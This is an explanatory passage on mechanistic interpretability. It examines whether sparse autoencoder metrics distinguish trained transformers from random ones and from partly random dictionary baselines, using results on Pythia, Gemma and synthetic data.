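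Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used the first kind on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK dictionaries on five versions of each model:

- the trained transformer
- a transformer with all weights redrawn at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
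- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept
- the transformer at step 0, before any training
- a control, which is the trained transformer with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding each time a token appears

They scored 100 latents from each dictionary by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained transformer and the three random ones overlapped, while the control was near chance. The random transformers' reconstruction measures were also closer to the trained transformer's than to the control's. In the smallest model, the random transformers scored lower on interpretability than the trained one. This fits a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, in which interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

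Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. Larger models had larger dictionaries, and Heap and colleagues suggest that latents in larger dictionaries are more specific and so easier to describe. Since the rise also appeared in random transformers, it isn't evidence of learning. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretability scores generally rose with dictionary size, even though most types of dictionary became worse at isolating concepts.

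The trained and random transformers did differ in how many different tokens activated a latent. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when all of a latent's activation falls on one token and rises as the activation spreads over more. Entropy increased in later layers of the trained transformers but not of the random ones, where it was generally lower. One latent in layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for instance, responded to the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Most of the random transformers' high-scoring latents were like this one, whereas the trained transformers also had high-scoring latents that responded to many different tokens.

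### Why random transformers have interpretable features

As in the experiments with probes on random copies of BERT, each token's fixed vector can still be recovered after many random layers, so a dictionary can learn a direction for "trainers". In the control, tokens have no fixed vectors, and scores fall to near chance. The random networks' scores stayed high when Heap and colleagues also randomized the embeddings, so high scores do not require learned relationships between words.

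They also offer a more general explanation. Suppose an activation vector is a sparse combination of features, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

which is a combination of the same features in new directions. The argument is exact only for a linear layer, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through random MLPs. Dictionaries reconstructed sparse inputs much more efficiently than unstructured noise, but this difference shrank once both had passed through an MLP. Random layers may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

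### Metrics that use labelled concepts

Karvonen and colleagues compared dictionaries from layer 10 of Pythia 1B before and after the model was trained. They too found only slightly higher interpretability scores for the trained model, but its advantage was much clearer on most metrics that use labelled concepts.

Sparse probing picks the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, then tests how well that latent classifies new texts. The dictionaries from the untrained model did about as well on this test as individual numbers from the residual stream, or worse. A probe on the untrained model's whole residual stream reached 84% accuracy, compared with 94% for the trained model, so the information about the concepts was present, but the dictionaries had failed to collect it in single latents.

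Heap and colleagues cite similar evidence from a 2024 study of transformers that process chess games. In that study, dictionaries recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

The untrained model did score higher on one metric, targeted probe perturbation. To compute it for a class of text, such as biographies of dentists, researchers delete the latents most relevant to that class and measure how much the accuracy of its probe falls, minus the average fall for the other classes. A high score means that different latents carry different classes. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing this score between models, because probes on the untrained model start from a much lower accuracy. That is a good reason for caution, but a lower start also leaves less accuracy to lose, so it doesn't by itself explain the higher score. Single-word latents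 might explain it, because deleting a latent for "dentist" would lower the accuracy of the dentist probe without affecting the others.

Karvonen and colleagues used only one untrained network, and Heap and colleagues repeated their experiment with different seeds only for the smallest model. With so few null networks, these comparisons show the size of the differences better than their statistical significance.

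### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used the second kind of null model, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained three restricted versions of each dictionary:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at or above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
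- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table shows results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 active latents. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. The last row gives the expected score for a dictionary that contributes nothing.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
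|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| No contribution | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their results as baseline scores of 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for trained dictionaries. They conclude that current sparse autoencoders don't reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. But the baseline score for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the one for editing from the soft-frozen decoder, and no single baseline in the table matches the trained dictionary on every measure.

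The editing test replaces some of the latents for one city with those for another, for example to change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping French as its answer for the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing gets about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, which averages to 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.554 is close to no effect. In layer 19, even the fully trained dictionary scored only 0.512. In Llama 3 8B, the trained dictionary scored 0.527, and a JumpReLU baseline that explained none of the variance scored 0.485. Similar scores in those two layers mean little, because the test barely detects an effect of any dictionary there.

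### How random are the baselines?

The soft-frozen decoder did best on editing, but its directions can still change a lot during training. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any particular feature direction lying within the allowed range of even one starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. They infer that the baseline succeeds through extremely small adjustments. However, the allowed range, a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, permits a turn of up to 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with a given feature. By calculation, the permitted turn could raise this to about 0.6, so the soft-frozen directions may contain much of what an unrestricted dictionary would learn.

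The two decoder baselines are also weak nulls for probing and interpretability. Both metrics use only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder, and the encoder is fully trainable in these baselines. The random decoder limits the encoder only indirectly, since each latent has to be active when its direction helps the reconstruction.

The frozen encoder is a better null for those two metrics, and it does worse on both. Only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. Its probing accuracy with one latent was 0.638, close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues report for probing values taken directly from the residual stream at the same layer. Training the dictionary therefore seems to help find concepts, although the improvement from 0.65 to 0.72 is modest.

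Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the baselines do well on probing because a dictionary has so many latents that some match a concept by chance. Such a match can still be real and persist on new texts, as with circuits found in random networks.

The experiments used three random seeds, so the tests can miss real differences. In Llama 3 8B, the trained BatchTopK dictionary had a probing accuracy of 0.766 and one frozen-decoder version had 0.709, but this gap of 0.057 was not significant. Given the reported variation between seeds, the gap would have to be about 0.065 to be significant in an ordinary t-test. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new type of sparse autoencoder also train all three baselines, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap on each metric separately.

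### A synthetic test with known features

Nobody knows the true features in a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point from about 20 of them. The dictionaries had the right number of latents and the right sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

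When all the features were equally common, the BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries explained 67% of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, the dictionaries explained 71% of the variance, and BatchTopK recovered 9% of the features and JumpReLU 7%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

By calculation, an untrained dictionary of 3,200 random directions would explain about 63% of the variance by adding up the 20 directions closest to each data point, suitably scaled. That is close to the 67% that Korznikov and colleagues treat as fairly good reconstruction. With so many directions in so few dimensions, it is easy to reconstruct the data well without finding any true features.

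The failure also depends on the type of dictionary. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, and 43% when they weren't. Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK's success carries over to real activations, because its restricted versions were also competitive on Gemma. They later ran the same four types on SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso whose features are correlated in more structured ways. With 100 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.825 for TopK and 0.375 to 0.499 for the other three. The synthetic results are therefore good evidence that a dictionary can explain much of the variance without recovering the features, but not that sparse autoencoders in general can't recover them.

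### Similar averages, different features

Heap and colleagues don't claim that dictionaries find nothing more in trained transformers than in random ones. Suppose half of a trained transformer's latents respond to single words and half to abstract topics, and the judge finds both kinds equally easy to predict. The average score would be the same as for a random transformer with only single-word latents, but that wouldn't make the abstract latents spurious.

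Testing an individual latent requires a null distribution of comparable latents. A researcher could build one by training dictionaries on many random transformers and selecting latents with similar entropy and activation frequency. The sample size would be the number of random transformers, not the number of latents.

If the researcher picked the latent because it was the most striking of 73,728, the test needs a repeated-search null, consisting of the most striking latent from each random transformer. A latent that passes reflects something the transformer learned, but the transformer may not use it. Checking whether it does requires an intervention, such as ablating the latent and comparing the damage with the damage from ablating other latents of similar strength.
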